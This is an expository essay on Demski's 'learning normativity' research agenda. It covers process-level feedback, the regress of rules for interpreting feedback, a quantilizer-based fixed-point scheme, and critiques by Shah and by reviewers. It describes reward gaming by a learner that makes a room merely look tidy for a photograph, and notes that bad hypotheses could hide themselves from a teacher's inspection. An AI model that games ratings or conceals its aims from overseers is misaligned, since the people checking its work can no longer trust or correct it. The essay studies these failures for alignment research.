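*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's later defence of the agenda, explains what such a learner would need. The teacher should be able to give feedback with stated uncertainty, and the learner should be able to revise its interpretation of earlier feedback. The teacher should also be able to judge how the learner reached an answer, which Demski calls process-level feedback. For example, an owner could object to the robot's thought "the photograph will look tidy" even if the robot did clean the room. Ratings of results can't rule out a learner that aims only for approval, like the human simulator, because that learner fits them best, so the teacher needs another way to reject that aim.

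Rejecting one bad hypothesis isn't enough, because similar ones remain. Suppose a learner assigns a probability of 20 per cent to each of four slightly different versions of "make the photograph look tidy" and 20 per cent to "clean the room". If the owner rejects one of the four versions, the usual arithmetic raises each remaining hypothesis to 25 per cent. The other three bad versions still total 75 per cent, and the owner would have to find every one. Demski wants the learner to generalise from the rejection and distrust all the similar versions.

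To learn from the teacher's objections, the learner needs a rule for generalising from them, and that rule could be wrong too. The teacher might correct the rule, but the learner would then need another rule for interpreting that correction, and so on without end. Adding a separate overseer doesn't stop the regress, because nobody oversees the overseer. People can give useful feedback at only a few of these levels of rules, so Demski wants lessons from one level to carry over to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level.

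### An attempt at all the levels at once

Demski's own attempt uses *quantilizers*. A quantilizer takes options from a source that people consider reasonably safe and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth, rather than choosing the option with the highest score. This limits the damage if the score is wrong. The scoring function, the source and the fraction are all inputs that could be mistaken. In Demski's scheme, other quantilizers choose these inputs, and further quantilizers choose the inputs for those.

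To avoid building infinitely many levels, Demski bundles an output with all three ingredients into a package. The system draws three packages at random, takes the scoring function from the first, the safe source from the second and the fraction from the third, and uses them to choose a new package. He looks for a distribution of packages that this step leaves unchanged. Adding another level would then make no difference, so this one distribution can replace all the levels. Feedback at any level becomes feedback about packages, and the system uses it to revise its initial distribution.

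Demski pointed out that the scheme falls short of his own requirements. The system converts each piece of feedback into a fixed change in its beliefs, so it can't reinterpret the feedback later. Bad packages at the start could also select harmless-looking successors that still serve their aims, and then disappear. A teacher who examined the final distribution would find nothing to object to. The scheme would also require an enormous amount of computation.

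Shah doubted that a learner needs all this. When people reason about abstract rules, they often overlook things they would notice in a concrete case, so their feedback at high levels may be poor. He thought a fixed way of interpreting feedback could be good enough if the learner stayed uncertain about each piece and had an adequate idea of what being helpful means. He suspected the noisily rational model works well mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. He also preferred people to give feedback as the system acts, whereas Demski's idealised scheme collects it all at the beginning.

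Demski doesn't seem to have replied to this directly, but *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* contains an answer. If a machine is uncertain about values but resolves that uncertainty by a fixed rule, its designers need a perfect rule instead of a perfect goal. They may intend the rule as a rough guide to what is good, but the machine treats it as exact.

Which of them is right depends on the kind of mistakes the fixed rule makes. If the owner sometimes presses the wrong star by accident, an uncertain learner needs only more ratings. If the owner always gives five stars to a tidy photograph, treating each rating as noisy slows the learner down, but it still reaches the wrong conclusion. Shah's position therefore needs an interpretation whose systematic errors are small enough to tolerate. That is plausible for an assistant with a narrow job and a teacher who checks its work, but much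 harder to establish for a system that will act in situations its designers never considered.

Demski's proposal is still a list of requirements. Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, concluded that it describes a worthwhile class of open problems but not yet a method. He also criticised the language example, because journalists and novelists follow different norms and neither is closer to a single correct usage. A learner that examines its own reasoning may likewise settle on different norms depending on where it starts.

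In the comments on Demski's later essay, a reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, judges them and modifies the system, including itself. Demski agreed that no single requirement has to take years to meet, but he expected combining them to be difficult. If hypotheses also include claims about how to judge hypotheses, an observation that changes how much the learner trusts one hypothesis also changes how it judges the others. It is unclear how the learner should then update its beliefs.
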